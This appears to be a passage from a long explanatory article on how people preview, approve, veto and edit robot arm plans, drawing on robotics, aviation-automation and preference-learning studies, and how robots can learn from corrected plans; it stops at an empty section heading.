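Lee and colleagues' model, MolmoAct, draws its intended route before it moves. The route is a line through at most five points on the camera image. The points start at the gripper and are spread evenly over the rest of the task. The model estimates depth, then draws the line, then generates the next short movement. A person can look at the line and draw a different one, which the software adds to the image the model receives.

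Lee and colleagues tested this with a real arm, a clean bowl and a dirty bowl. They gave an ambiguous instruction to pick up "the bowl", waited for the arm to head for one, and tried to redirect it to the other. Drawing a line to the other bowl worked 75% of the time, 33 percentage points more than giving new verbal instructions. The test covered only one task, with 15 trials per method, but the result is plausible because a line to a particular bowl is hard to misinterpret.

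The 75% is a success score, so it doesn't measure how closely the gripper followed the line. The model uses the line as guidance, and nothing forces the arm to stay on it. The model also draws a new line as the task proceeds, so the line the person approved may not guide the last part of the movement.

The line also leaves out depth. On a flat image, a route in front of the laptop's screen can look the same as a route behind it. Five points are enough for a smooth curve, but a quick detour round a lamp could fall between two of them. The line is therefore better for checking which object the robot is heading for than whether it will hit something on the way.

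### Predicted videos and their optimism

A video can show the arm, the objects and the result together. Video models for robots work in two main ways. Some take the robot's planned movements and predict what the camera will see. Others generate the video first, and a separate network then works out movements that would produce it. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, warns that in the second design, errors in the video can carry over into the movements.

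The most encouraging result comes from *ActTrail* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model that predicts where points in the first image will move and uses these tracks to guide the video. People watched predicted videos of 52 real trials and judged whether each trial would succeed. In the trials, a robot grasped a tube, placed a tube in a centrifuge or attached a pipette tip. With this model's videos, people's answers matched the real outcome 94.2% of the time, compared with 82.7% for videos from an older model, DreamDojo. On the pipette tip, the most delicate task, they matched 87.5% of the time with the new model and 62.5% with DreamDojo.

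These were short tasks, and Tian and colleagues had trained the model on 50 or 60 examples of each. An inaccurate video can also lead to a correct verdict, as in one tube-placing trial where DreamDojo's video put an object in the wrong place.

Longer and more varied tasks are much harder to predict. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded robots picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. About 40% of the attempts failed. They gave seven video models the same starting images and movements and compared the predicted outcomes with the recordings. On their main robot, the best model scored 72.5 out of 100 for physical outcomes in the first 30 seconds and 60.3 over whole episodes of about two minutes.

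That model predicted the arm's position very well, scoring 97 across three camera views. Most of its errors were about what happened to the objects. In one example from the benchmark, the video showed the gripper grasping a piece of fruit that the real gripper missed.

The direction of the errors matters even more for review. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) altered successful movements so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object too early, and measured how often each of 12 model configurations showed the failure. Scores ranged from 12.8 to 87.2 out of 100. With the lowest-scoring configuration, even a reviewer who made no mistakes would see a success in about 87% of the cases that should fail.

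Yang and colleagues call this "optimism bias" and suspect it comes from training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Further training on such data raised one DreamDojo model's completion of normal tasks from 14% to 92%, but lowered its score for preserving failures from 48.7 to 23.1. A company that chose its preview software by how well it predicts normal tasks could end up with software that doesn't show failures.

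### Keeping the robot to what the person approved

None of these mismatches makes previews useless, because a designer can limit how far the robot gets before someone or something checks again.

One way to keep the robot's actions closer to the preview is to plan and approve shorter segments. The video models' scores fell as the predictions grew longer, and a short segment also gives colleagues less time to move the laptop. But very short segments would take too long to review. If a person spent 12 seconds on each 0.4-second burst, a 20-second task would need 10 minutes of review. A single step, such as picking up the mug, is a more practical unit, and Wu and colleagues' software also checks plans one step at a time.

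The robot can also look at the scene again just before it moves. If the laptop has shifted by more than a centimetre or two since planning, the software cancels the approval and asks for a new plan. This check detects that the colleague moved the laptop, but the same detector will probably miss the glass again, so a person still has to compare the robot's picture with the real desk.

During the movement, software can stop the arm when it leaves the approved tolerance. The arm needs some distance to stop:

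stopping distance = v × delay + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration. At half a metre a second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the arm travels another 7.5 cm. At half that speed, it travels about 3 cm. The gap between the previewed path and the laptop should therefore exceed the tolerance and the stopping distance together, with a margin for alignment error.

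The same rule could make approval meaningful for a vision-language-action model. The person would approve a three-dimensional corridor, such as the space within 3 cm of a line behind the laptop, and the model would choose its own bursts inside it. If a burst would take the arm or the mug outside the corridor, the robot would stop for a new review.

A corridor constrains only the path, so the robot also needs to check the outcome after each step. If the gripper should be holding a mug 8 cm wide but its fingers have closed completely, the gripper is empty, and the robot can stop before it tries to put the mug on the shelf. This kind of check can't protect the laptop from spilled coffee, because the laptop is already wet by the time a sensor can detect the spill.

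## Approving, vetoing and editing a plan

When a robot stops at the edge of its approved corridor or detects that its gripper is empty, a person has to decide what it does next. The result depends on what the system does if the person doesn't respond, and on how much of the plan the person can change.

### Approval, timed veto and required choice

With approval, the robot shows its plan and stays still until the person says yes. With a timed veto, it shows the plan, starts a countdown and moves when the time runs out unless the person objects. With a required choice, the person must either pick one of several plans or supply part of the plan, such as which shelf the mug goes on. Users of Malek and colleagues' planner, for example, choose from four routes.

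Engineers often compare such arrangements on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 in a report on remotely operated undersea robots. The scale runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the person. The table gives the levels closest to a preview, in the wording that later became standard.

| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement | If the person says nothing |
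|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Offers all the options, or narrows them to a few | Required choice | The robot stays still |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice only | The robot stays still |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval | The robot stays still |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Timed veto | The robot moves |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | No review | The robot has already moved |

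Levels 5 and 6 are next to each other on the scale, but if the person says nothing, the robot stays still at level 5 and moves at level 6 once the countdown ends. It moves whether the person is silent because they agree with the plan, are still walking round the desk to look at the robot's elbow, or have turned away to answer the phone.

Lost messages have a similar effect. A lost approval only delays the arm, but if the network drops a veto, the arm carries the coffee over the keyboard. A safer countdown would start only after the headset confirms that it has drawn the whole plan, and would stop if the connection failed.

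The time limit itself also lets some errors through. If people who run out of time don't object, then

share of bad plans stopped = hit rate × share of reviews finished in time

An unbiased reviewer with the average sensitivity of headset users in Rosen and colleagues' experiment would flag 81% of collisions. If a third of reviews are unfinished when the countdown ends, the reviewer would stop only 54%. A cautious person could veto every plan they hadn't finished checking, but the countdown would then be a clumsy way of asking for approval.

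Waiting can be risky too. A robot holding a pan over a hot hob needs to put it somewhere safe before stopping for approval. People who have to choose from a list may accept the best of several bad options, so the list should include "none of these".

### When pilots consent to something they have misunderstood

Airline pilots have worked with approval and veto for decades, under the names "management by consent" and "management by exception". *Automation Management Strategies* describes a survey of 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent, mostly because it kept them in control. They were more inclined to favour management by exception when they were short of time, had a high workload or were doing a less critical task. Of those surveyed, 78.2% said automation had surprised them at some point.

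Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well consent works. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions, called clearances. The cockpit automation proposed how to carry out each clearance, and the pilots could reject the proposal. Each descent contained a different conflict for them to find.

The conflicts were of two kinds, which Olson and Sarter (1999) define in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, for example because it tells the pilot to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. A robot that tries to put a mug on a full shelf has the same kind of conflict. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or does it in an undesirable way, as when a robot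 takes the mug to the right shelf but carries it over the keyboard.

Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

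*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example of automation doing too much. On the 757 and many other Boeing aircraft, if a pilot selects a different landing runway, the flight computer deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent. This makes sense if the new runway faces the other way, but if it is a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to keep to those limits. Pilots often don't notice the deletion because they check only that the computer has done what they asked.

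In a simulator study that Olson cites from his doctoral thesis, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the computer page that revealed an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. The thesis had much the same findings as the 2001 experiment. It also links poor error detection to high trust in air traffic control and, more surprisingly, to low trust in the automation.

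Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current aircraft were the least likely to notice when the automation was behaving incorrectly. Olson suspects that they had forgotten some of their training and hadn't yet seen enough to make up for it. A second person may not help much. Olson reports that a second crew member catches relatively few errors because both pilots see the situation in much the same way.

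These results carry over to robots only loosely. The pilots had to fly an aircraft while they checked the automation's proposals, whereas a person reviewing the route a robot plans for a mug can give it their full attention. But the pilots were trained professionals, and many people who review a household robot's plans won't be. The results do suggest that an easy improvement could be to list, next to the approval button, anything the robot will do that the person didn't ask for, such as "close the laptop" or "move the glass".

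### How little a veto tells the robot

A person might veto the plan because the mug's route crosses the laptop, because the mug tilts, or because it's the wrong mug, but the planner receives the same "no" each time. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, while pointing to one of the thousand 10 cm cubes in a cubic metre can carry about ten.

After a veto, a deterministic planner returns the same route unless something else changes. A randomised planner, like the one in Rosen and colleagues' system, returns a different route, which may have the same fault. Suppose 80% of the planner's routes to the shelf cross the laptop because the shortest one does. Someone who judged every route correctly would need to look at five, on average, to find a good one.

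Real reviewers make mistakes, and every new route gives them another chance to approve a bad one. Take the reviewer who flags 81% of bad routes and 19% of good ones. In each round, they approve a bad route with a probability of 0.8 × 0.19, or about 15%, and a good route with a probability of 0.2 × 0.81, or about 16%. Otherwise they veto the route and the planner tries again. The robot moves only after an approval, so

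share of approved routes that are bad = 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.162) ≈ 48%

Although this reviewer catches four out of five bad routes, the coffee still passes over the keyboard almost half the time. The calculation assumes that the reviewer judges each route independently. In practice, someone who has just noticed the laptop will look for it in the next route and probably do better.

Requiring the person to choose between routes doesn't solve the problem if the same planner produces them all. If each route independently has an 80% chance of crossing the laptop, the chance that all four cross it is 0.8⁴, or 41%. An edit can help more because it changes which routes the planner produces. If a virtual block over the keyboard cut the share of bad routes from 80% to 20%, the same reviewer would end up approving a bad route about 6% of the time.

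A designer who wants to keep the veto button could add a short list of reasons to it, such as "too close to something" or "wrong object". Choosing a reason takes the person one extra tap, and the software can then change the right part of the plan.

### What each kind of edit fixes, and what it can break

Dragging a waypoint works well when a route is nearly right. Carriero, Calzone and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a HoloLens 2 headset app in which the user drags a virtual gripper to its goal and the software draws a straight path to it. The user can then pull individual waypoints sideways, for instance round an obstacle. The software displays a smooth curve through the new points, and the robot moves when the user presses a button.

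A smooth curve can shift in places the user didn't touch. Suppose a path has five evenly spaced waypoints in a straight line, and the user drags the middle one 20 cm away from the laptop. This app's curve, an ordinary cubic spline, then swings 2 to 3 cm the other way near both ends of the path, which could be enough to clip a lamp beside the starting point.

Going round a point 30 cm to the side also lengthens a 60 cm path to at least 85 cm. If the software keeps the original duration, the mug travels about 40% faster and the coffee is more likely to spill.

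Carriero and colleagues' software checks whether the gripper can reach its goal, and shows the robot's reachable space in red if it can't. Even when the goal is within reach, the straight path to it may pass outside the reachable space, and the user has to drag the waypoints there back inside. The software doesn't yet check for collisions, so the user has to look for them again after every edit.

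A person can move the goal if the mug is heading for the wrong shelf, or move the grasp if the robot's fingers would dip into the coffee. These edits can make later steps wrong. If the person moves the grasp 4 cm down the mug and the gripper still opens at the old height, the robot drops the mug from 4 cm above the shelf. If they move the grasp up by the same amount, the robot pushes the mug into the shelf. The software therefore has to recalculate the release height from the new grasp.

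A virtual obstacle is best for an object missing from the planner's model of the scene, like the laptop. It also applies to later plans, so someone has to delete it when the owner takes the laptop away, or the robot will keep detouring around an empty space. An oversized virtual obstacle may leave no route at all. The planner then reports a failure, which is safe but not very helpful unless the interface also shows which virtual obstacle is in the way.

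Some faults are easiest to fix by entering a number, including many that are hard to see in a picture, such as errors in speed, tilt or force. But a number's meaning depends on its unit and on the mode the machine is in. Olson describes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew meant to set a descent angle of about 3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and applied the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. A robot interface can reduce this risk by printing the unit beside the number and redrawing the movement at once.

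Reordering steps can fix a plan in which a one-armed robot picks up a mug before it opens the fridge. The new order may break another step's precondition, which software can check. It can also leave the arm in an awkward position. *SHRIMP*, which describes a system that turns spoken-style requests into robot plans, reports that some plans failed because a changed order of steps had bent the arm's joints so that it couldn't reach its next pose. A reader couldn't have spotted this problem from the list of steps.

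Rewording the request requires the least knowledge of robots, and it's the natural way to fix a wrong goal. However, it can affect more of the plan than other edits. A language model that rewrites the plan may fix the fault but also change steps that were fine, so the person has to review everything again. Software could limit this by locking the steps the person has already approved and highlighting the rest.

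Any of these edits could be deleted, as the altitude limits were. Suppose a person puts a virtual block over the laptop and then chooses a different shelf. If the software treats the block as part of the old plan and deletes it, the person will see the mug heading for the correct shelf and may not notice that its route crosses the keyboard again.

Automatic repairs can have unwanted effects too. Before SHRIMP displays a plan, its software checks whether an arm or the object it is carrying would hit anything else on the table, and raises the path if so. With a laptop in the way, this repair would lift the coffee over the keyboard, which the person wanted to avoid.

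### Dragging waypoints or guiding the arm by hand

Many robot arms let a person set a path by taking hold of the arm, moving it through the task and saving positions along the way. Carriero and colleagues compared this method with their headset app in a study of 45 people. Participants first had to choose a spot on the far side of an obstacle, within the robot's reach, and place a sheet of paper marked with a target there. They then had to get the robot to carry a car part round or over the obstacle and put it on the target.

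| Average score, from 0 to 100 | Guiding by hand | Headset |
|---|---|---|
| Usability (higher is better) | 74.6 | 80.8 |
| Physical demand (lower is better) | 23.8 | 13.9 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 28.6 | 36.2 |
| Mental demand, 14 people experienced with AR | 29.6 | 31.1 |
| Mental demand, the other 31 people | 28.1 | 38.6 |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant. Overall workload, which combines these two kinds of demand with four other ratings, did not differ significantly. The extra mental effort came almost entirely from people with less AR experience, so Carriero and colleagues expect that training would reduce it.

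All participants guided the arm by hand first and then used the headset. The researchers chose this order because the headset shows how far the robot can reach, which would have revealed the answer to the first part of the task. But participants already knew the task when they used the headset, which may have raised its usability score and lowered its demand scores.

The results come only from questionnaires, which people filled in whether or not they had completed the task, so they don't show which method was faster or gave better paths. For a household robot, the headset has a safety advantage that the study didn't measure, because the person can try out a bad route without moving a real mug. But guiding by hand lets the person feel at once when the arm can't bend any further.

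### Revising a plan by talking

Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani (2025), in *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning*, let people revise a behaviour tree by speaking. Their software builds the tree from one video of a person doing a task, then translates the numbers in it into labels, so a cup on a plate might become "plate center, touching, turning 90°". The user reads the tree on a screen and asks for changes, which the language model GPT-4o makes. The user can repeat this as often as they like, and can restore the previous version if a change goes wrong.

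One of the researchers first used it to repair two failed plans. In one, the cameras had misjudged the height of a jug, and the robot knocked its spout against the glass. The researcher asked, in effect, for water "without touching the glass", and the model changed the spout's label from "below" to "above" the rim. In the other, the robot wiped a tray so unevenly that it lifted the sponge off the surface at one point and pressed down with more than 60 newtons at another. When the researcher explained that the task was to clean a tray with a sponge, the model corrected all the heights. It also made the arm less stiff, which the researcher hadn't asked for. This extra change helped, but pilots were most likely to miss changes of this type.

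The labels make a plan easy to read, but they limit what the user can specify. The software has only three heights, and it converts a new "above" into 15 cm, so a user can't use the labels to place the spout 5 cm above the glass.

Ten people, four of whom had never programmed a robot, then tried the system. They started with a plan that cleaned part of a tray and had to extend it to the whole surface. All ten ended up with a plan that worked, after 2.4 rounds on average. Three people did it with a single command that listed the points the sponge should touch. Others added one point at a time, and one asked the robot to clean the bottom part as well.

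Users considered four of their 24 requests only partly successful and three unsatisfactory. In some cases the model had made only some of the requested changes, and in others it had added changes that nobody wanted. The option to restore the previous tree was useful because people could rephrase a request without first repairing the tree.

The average of 2.4 rounds is encouraging, but it comes from one simple task with a clear finish. Merlo and colleagues didn't compare speech with any other method. Participants knew that the plan was incomplete, so they didn't have to discover an error, and they judged each revision from the tree alone. Merlo and colleagues suggest adding a simulator so that people can check the movement too.

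In a separate test, the researchers gave the model 20 differently worded requests to pour more or less water, and it handled 17 properly. When asked to leave "a little less space in the glass", it poured less water instead of more, perhaps because of the word "less". When asked to stop before the glass got too full, it only made the robot tilt the jug back more slowly. Newer models would probably handle these requests correctly, but both changes seem plausible, and a person who only checked that the plan had changed might well approve them.

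### More control without more success

*SHRIMP* combines most of these ways of editing. The user types a request, and the language model GPT-5.1 turns it into steps for two robot arms. The user can expand each large step, such as "pick and place", into smaller ones, such as "move to pose" and "release". The user can also watch the plan in a physics simulation, go through it step by step, reword the request, add or reorder steps, and change the numbers in them. A red arrow in the simulation marks a pose while the user edits it. The software keeps earlier versions of the plan.

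Its designers tested it with 35 people. Each person got one of three tasks: setting a table, pouring the contents of two cups into a bowl, or clearing a table into a box. They did the task three times, in varying order, with up to ten minutes of planning each time:

- **No visible plan:** They could reword the request and watch the simulation, but couldn't see the steps.
- **Viewing only:** They could also see the large steps, but couldn't open or edit them.
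- **Viewing and editing:** They had the full system.

Letting people view and edit the plan, rather than showing them no plan, raised their sense of control from 3.15 to 3.50 out of 5 and their rating of the system's transparency from 4.34 to 4.77 out of 7. Viewing and editing also felt like more work than viewing only, with an average task load of 37.9 out of 100 compared with 29.9. All three differences were statistically significant. Task success and usability did not differ significantly between the versions, and usability was below average in all of them.

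The study doesn't establish the designers' conclusion that people need both to see the plan and to interact with it, though the conclusion may be right. The view-only version did not differ significantly from either of the other versions in control or transparency, so the results don't show which of the two it was closer to. The full system also added several features at once, so the benefit may have come from opening up the small steps rather than from editing them.

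People felt more in control but did not do significantly better. One reason is that the questionnaire measured whether the system let people do things their own way and make their own decisions, and a person can answer yes to both and still put the spoon in the wrong place.

All three versions also included the simulation. Someone who saw the cup land on the wrong side of the bowl could reword the request and try again, even without seeing the plan. The study therefore compares ways of correcting a plan after a preview, and it isn't evidence that previews make no difference to success.

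People put more effort into their plans with the full system, revising them 6.9 times on average, compared with 3.7 times when no plan was visible, and running the simulation 7.6 times instead of 4.7. But participants who struggled to position an object often reworded the request repeatedly when they could have changed a number. One person with the full system kept typing distances in inches into the request. The designers point out that a person who thinks "next to the bowl" may not realise that this corresponds to a value on the y-axis.

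Other problems could not be fixed by editing the plan, or were at least hard to trace. Six people complained that similar requests produced different plans, and one was baffled that the same request had worked in the first trial and failed in the next two. The object detection was sensitive to sunlight from a large window. A new plan could take up to a minute and a half to generate, so at worst a person could generate only six in the ten minutes.

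The study could also have missed a real improvement. It scored success from 0 to 3, which left little room for differences among 35 people, and people got better from one trial to the next whichever version they used. The results suggest that editing had no large effect on success in these tasks.

The extra load was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest of the three tasks, where the robot usually had the positions right already and there was little to edit. An interface could therefore start with the large steps and show the small ones when the person asks for them or when a simulated step fails. It could also suggest a better editing tool. For example, if someone rewords the position of a cup for the third time, it could highlight the cup in the simulation and let them drag it into place.

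## What a robot can learn from a corrected plan

If someone drags the mug's route around the laptop on Monday, the robot may still plan to cross the keyboard on Tuesday, because the edit fixed one run without changing how the robot plans. Whether a correction should apply to later plans depends on why the person made it, which the robot usually has to infer.

### Repairing one run or changing later plans

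Some methods are meant to correct only the current run. MIT EECS's *Robotic helper making mistakes?* describes one in which a person redirects a robot that is about to miss a bowl. The person can point to the bowl on a screen, trace a route to it, or nudge the arm. The correction is quick because nobody has to retrain the robot's model, but the next run uses the same model and may repeat the mistake.

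Losey and colleagues compared repairing a robot's path with learning from the correction. In their simulation, a robot carried coffee over a laptop and a simulated person pushed the robot away from it. One version of the robot bent the rest of its path in the direction of each push. The other treated the push as evidence that its objective was wrong, revised the objective and planned the whole path again. The learning version needed fewer corrections and avoided the laptop by itself after four of them.

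The researchers also had ten people correct a real robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. People spent less time and used less force correcting a robot that learned from their pushes than one that yielded and then returned to its old path. They rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other robot. The low score is unsurprising because the other robot didn't learn anything from the pushes.

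That learning applied to the rest of the current task. To make a correction last longer, the software has to store it. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that extracts reusable knowledge from spoken-style corrections and retrieves it when a new task looks or sounds similar. In the first round, the system needed half as many corrections as methods in which a language model wrote robot code directly. It needed few or none after two rounds.

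Stored lessons can also go out of date. Liang, Kruk and colleagues tested software agents on robot manipulation and online shopping with users whose preferences changed partway through. Agents with an explicit memory and two channels of feedback adapted faster than agents that lacked either.

### One dragged waypoint fits several lessons

Suppose a robot plans to carry coffee across a laptop's keyboard at a height of 30 cm. The person drags the middle waypoint to one side of the laptop and down to 10 cm. The robot could draw at least four lessons from this edit, and they would lead to different plans the next day.

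| Lesson | Same laptop tomorrow | A phone in its place tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid this laptop | Goes round | Crosses the phone at 30 cm |
| Avoid all electronics | Goes round | Goes round |
| Keep mugs low | Crosses the keyboard at 10 cm | Crosses the phone at 10 cm |
| Take this route today | Crosses the keyboard at 30 cm | Crosses the phone at 30 cm |

Most people would mean the second lesson, but the waypoint's new position fits all four equally well. The last would be right if, for example, the person was only making room for a visitor.

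### Learning from a slightly better plan

Jain and colleagues use a method called coactive learning, in which the person improves the robot's plan a little and the robot adjusts its preferences to match. The robot gives every trajectory a score:

score = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a feature, meaning a number that describes the trajectory, such as its length. Each w is a weight, which is positive if the robot should seek more of that feature and negative if it should seek less. Learning then proceeds in a loop:

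1. The planner generates several trajectories and ranks them by score.
2. The person accepts the top one or supplies a better one, which doesn't have to be the best possible.
3. The software updates the weights and returns to step 1.

The update is

new w = old w + φ(corrected trajectory) − φ(proposed trajectory)

In the mug example, the two features are the mug's height above the laptop's keyboard halfway along the route and the length of the route, both in metres. The robot starts with weights of 0 for height and −1 for length, so it chooses routes only by how short they are. The proposed route has features (0.3, 0.6) and the corrected one has (0.1, 0.85). Adding the difference, (−0.2, +0.25), to the starting weights gives new weights of −0.2 and −0.75.

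| Route | Height | Length | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High across the keyboard (proposed) | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.51 |
| Round the laptop (corrected) | 0.1 | 0.85 | −0.85 | −0.66 |
| Low across the keyboard | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.47 |

The corrected route now ranks closer to the proposed one, but the robot prefers the low route across the keyboard to both. It has learned to keep mugs low. More corrections won't properly fix this, because the low route and the detour differ only in length on the two features the robot uses. It can prefer the detour only if it prefers longer routes everywhere.

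Adding a third feature solves the problem. It is 1 if the mug passes over the laptop and 0 if it doesn't, and its weight starts at 0. The same edit now changes that weight to −1. The detour still scores −0.66, while the two routes across the keyboard drop to −1.51 and −1.47. One correction is now enough, so the choice of features can matter more than the number of corrections.

Jain and colleagues' software has a feature of this type, and attaches its weights to pairs of labels instead of individual objects. A correction involving coffee and a laptop changes the weight for "liquid" over "electronic", so it also applies to a phone. But the laptop is also labeled "fragile", so the same correction makes the robot less likely to carry coffee over a glass table. The person would have to make another correction to separate the effects of the two labels.

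*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) proves a limit on how far the robot's plans fall short of the best ones, averaged over T rounds. If each correction closes, on average, at least a fraction α of the gap between the proposed plan and the best one, the limit is proportional to 1/(α√T), so four times as many rounds halve it. Worse corrections add to the limit. The proof assumes that the person's preferences are a weighted sum of features the robot already has, which is false in the two-feature example.

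In one user study, five people each trained a Baxter robot on ten supermarket checkout tasks. They could choose a better trajectory from a ranked list in a simulator, or move the real arm to correct a waypoint. On average, a task took 5.5 minutes, with three choices from the list and two corrections by hand. People relied more on hand corrections for the harder tasks.

Participants stopped when they were satisfied with the top trajectory. On average, they rated their own final trajectories 3.8 out of 5 and other participants' trajectories 3.6. The study suggests that training is quick, but no group simply edited each plan, so the study doesn't show how much editing the learning saved.

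A separate test provides better evidence about later plans. An expert rated 1,300 checkout trajectories, and the software tried to rank the best one first. Over 20 rounds of feedback, its first choice earned an average of 89% of the highest rating available. A planner with handwritten preferences scored 57%, and one that used only geometry scored 40%. Software already trained on other tasks did better at first on new tasks, but the untrained version caught up with enough feedback.

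The test also included a method that treated every correction as the best possible trajectory. It scored only 45% because it accumulated contradictory examples. A person's edit is better evidence that the edited plan is an improvement than that it is the best possible plan.

### When an edit teaches too much

In the three-feature example, the edit also changed the weights for height and length, although the person may not have cared about either. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. It is common when people push a real arm, because a push meant to lower a cup can easily tilt it as well.

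Their remedy is to update only the feature that the correction changed most. In the mug example, that feature is whether the route passes over the laptop, so the robot learns to avoid the laptop and otherwise still prefers short routes. The features have to be on comparable scales. If length were measured in centimetres, it would change by 25, and the robot would learn to prefer long routes instead.

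Twelve people tried this rule and the ordinary one on a real arm. Updating one feature at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction. When the cup was both too high and tilted, the robot's final objective was also closer to the intended one. When the cup was too high but not tilted, the robot was better at keeping it upright but learned the right height less accurately.

People also make corrections that don't help. In an experiment in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and took over when they disliked its behaviour. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant and task. A person who edits a still preview has more time to think and would probably do better, but the robot should give a single edit limited weight.

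### What edits, vetoes and approvals tell the robot

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each response as a choice between options, some of which the person never sees listed. The probability of a choice is proportional to

exp(β × value of the robot behaviour that the choice leads to)

where β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is large, a choice is strong evidence about what they want. If β is zero, they choose at random and the robot can learn nothing.

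When a person edits a plan, the robot can infer that the corrected plan is better than the proposed one. It could also infer that the new waypoint is better than every other place the person could have dragged it. This second inference gives the robot more to learn from, but it is riskier because many people stop dragging once the route looks good enough.

A veto is harder to interpret. Jeon and colleagues interpret switching a robot off as a preference for it to stay where it is. But someone who vetoes a preview usually still wants the mug on the shelf and expects a better plan. The veto is therefore evidence only that the plan was worse than they expected, which is similar to how Jeon and colleagues interpret punishment. It doesn't identify the faulty feature. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize yes-or-no preferences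 for combining several kinds of quality into one ambiguous signal.

Jeon and colleagues suggest that robots could learn from a person's choice between types of feedback. If the person rejects a plan when they could easily have dragged a waypoint, the fault may be too large for a small edit to fix. For example, the robot may have planned to pick up the wrong mug.

An approval suggests that the plan was acceptable, but not that it was the best one or that the person liked every part of it. Coactive learning takes a cautious approach and leaves the weights unchanged, because the approved plan is the same as the proposed one and their difference is zero.

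A robot that does learn from approvals needs to allow for careless ones. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the robot has learned a bad rule, which would cause a visible fault in its next plan. A reviewer as good as the average headset user in Rosen and colleagues' collision experiment would approve about 19% of bad plans and 81% of good ones. That reviewer's approval would lower the chance of a bad rule from 20% to about 6%.

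If the reviewer inspects only one plan in ten and approves the rest unseen, they approve 92% of bad plans and 98% of good ones. An approval then lowers the chance that the plan is bad only to 19%. After ten approvals, the chance is still about 12%, if the reviewer's decisions are independent. A robot that assumed a careful inspection each time would calculate a chance below one in a million. Software could avoid some of this false confidence by ignoring any approval given before the animation finished.

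Silence during a timed veto is even weaker evidence, because the person may not have been there. To learn from it, the robot needs a model of when people object. *MILE* (2025) describes a model that predicts when a person will take over from a robot. In a study with a real robot, people intervened about 30% to 40% of the time, and the model predicted interventions better than a rule that always expected none. But *Q-OIL* found that people tend to step in when the robot stops making progress. If reviewers behave similarly, their silence may mean only that the mug is getting closer to the shelf.

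### Learning the reason from one sentence

Words can resolve some of the ambiguity in an edit. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues) combines a physical correction with what the person says. A language model receives the sentence, the proposed trajectory and the corrected one, then estimates which features the person cares about and how their weights should change. The software combines these estimates with the evidence from the correction. Someone who drags the waypoint and says "keep it away from the laptop" has largely ruled out the lesson about low mugs.

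Researchers at MIT and New York University go further with FLEX, which they describe in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026). FLEX uses one sentence to revise the robot's list of features. If the person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", GPT-4o applies up to three operations:

1. **Add:** It adds distance from the laptop if no existing feature covers it.
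2. **Generalise:** It works out the purpose of the correction and broadens the feature to all electronics.
3. **Mask:** It removes features that don't matter, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The language model also writes the code that computes each new feature. An update takes about five seconds, according to MIT figures reported in WATTBA's *Robot leidt uit één correctie af wat je eigenlijk bedoelt* (2026). The sentence determines only which features matter, and the robot still learns their weights from demonstrations of good trajectories.

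The researchers first tested FLEX on a simple grid with seven kinds of faulty feature list. On a scale from 0 for the worst route to 1 for the best, FLEX scored 0.91 when it only had to generalise, and 0.99 or 1.00 in the other six cases. A method that could only add features fell to 0.59 in two cases. When GPT-4o had to rewrite the whole list at once, it scored between 0.64 and 0.99.

The individual operations were less reliable than these scores suggest. In 105 trials of each, adding went wrong 8.6% of the time, generalising 5.7% and masking 3.8%. If the errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error.

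Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm that carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than two earlier methods. However, the researchers had chosen the preferences and had shown participants the ideal trajectory, so participants didn't have to decide what they wanted or notice a fault unaided. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended preferences, but no participant corrected the real arm directly.

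FLEX depends on the language model's common sense, so it works best for preferences that most people share. Someone might want coffee kept away from a borrowed laptop but not mind it passing over their own old phone. FLEX would probably keep coffee away from both. Even a newer language model would have no information about a personal reason that nobody had mentioned. FLEX also doesn't account for differences of degree, so "stay even further away from the laptop" doesn't increase the weight on distance.

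### Checking the lesson in the next plan

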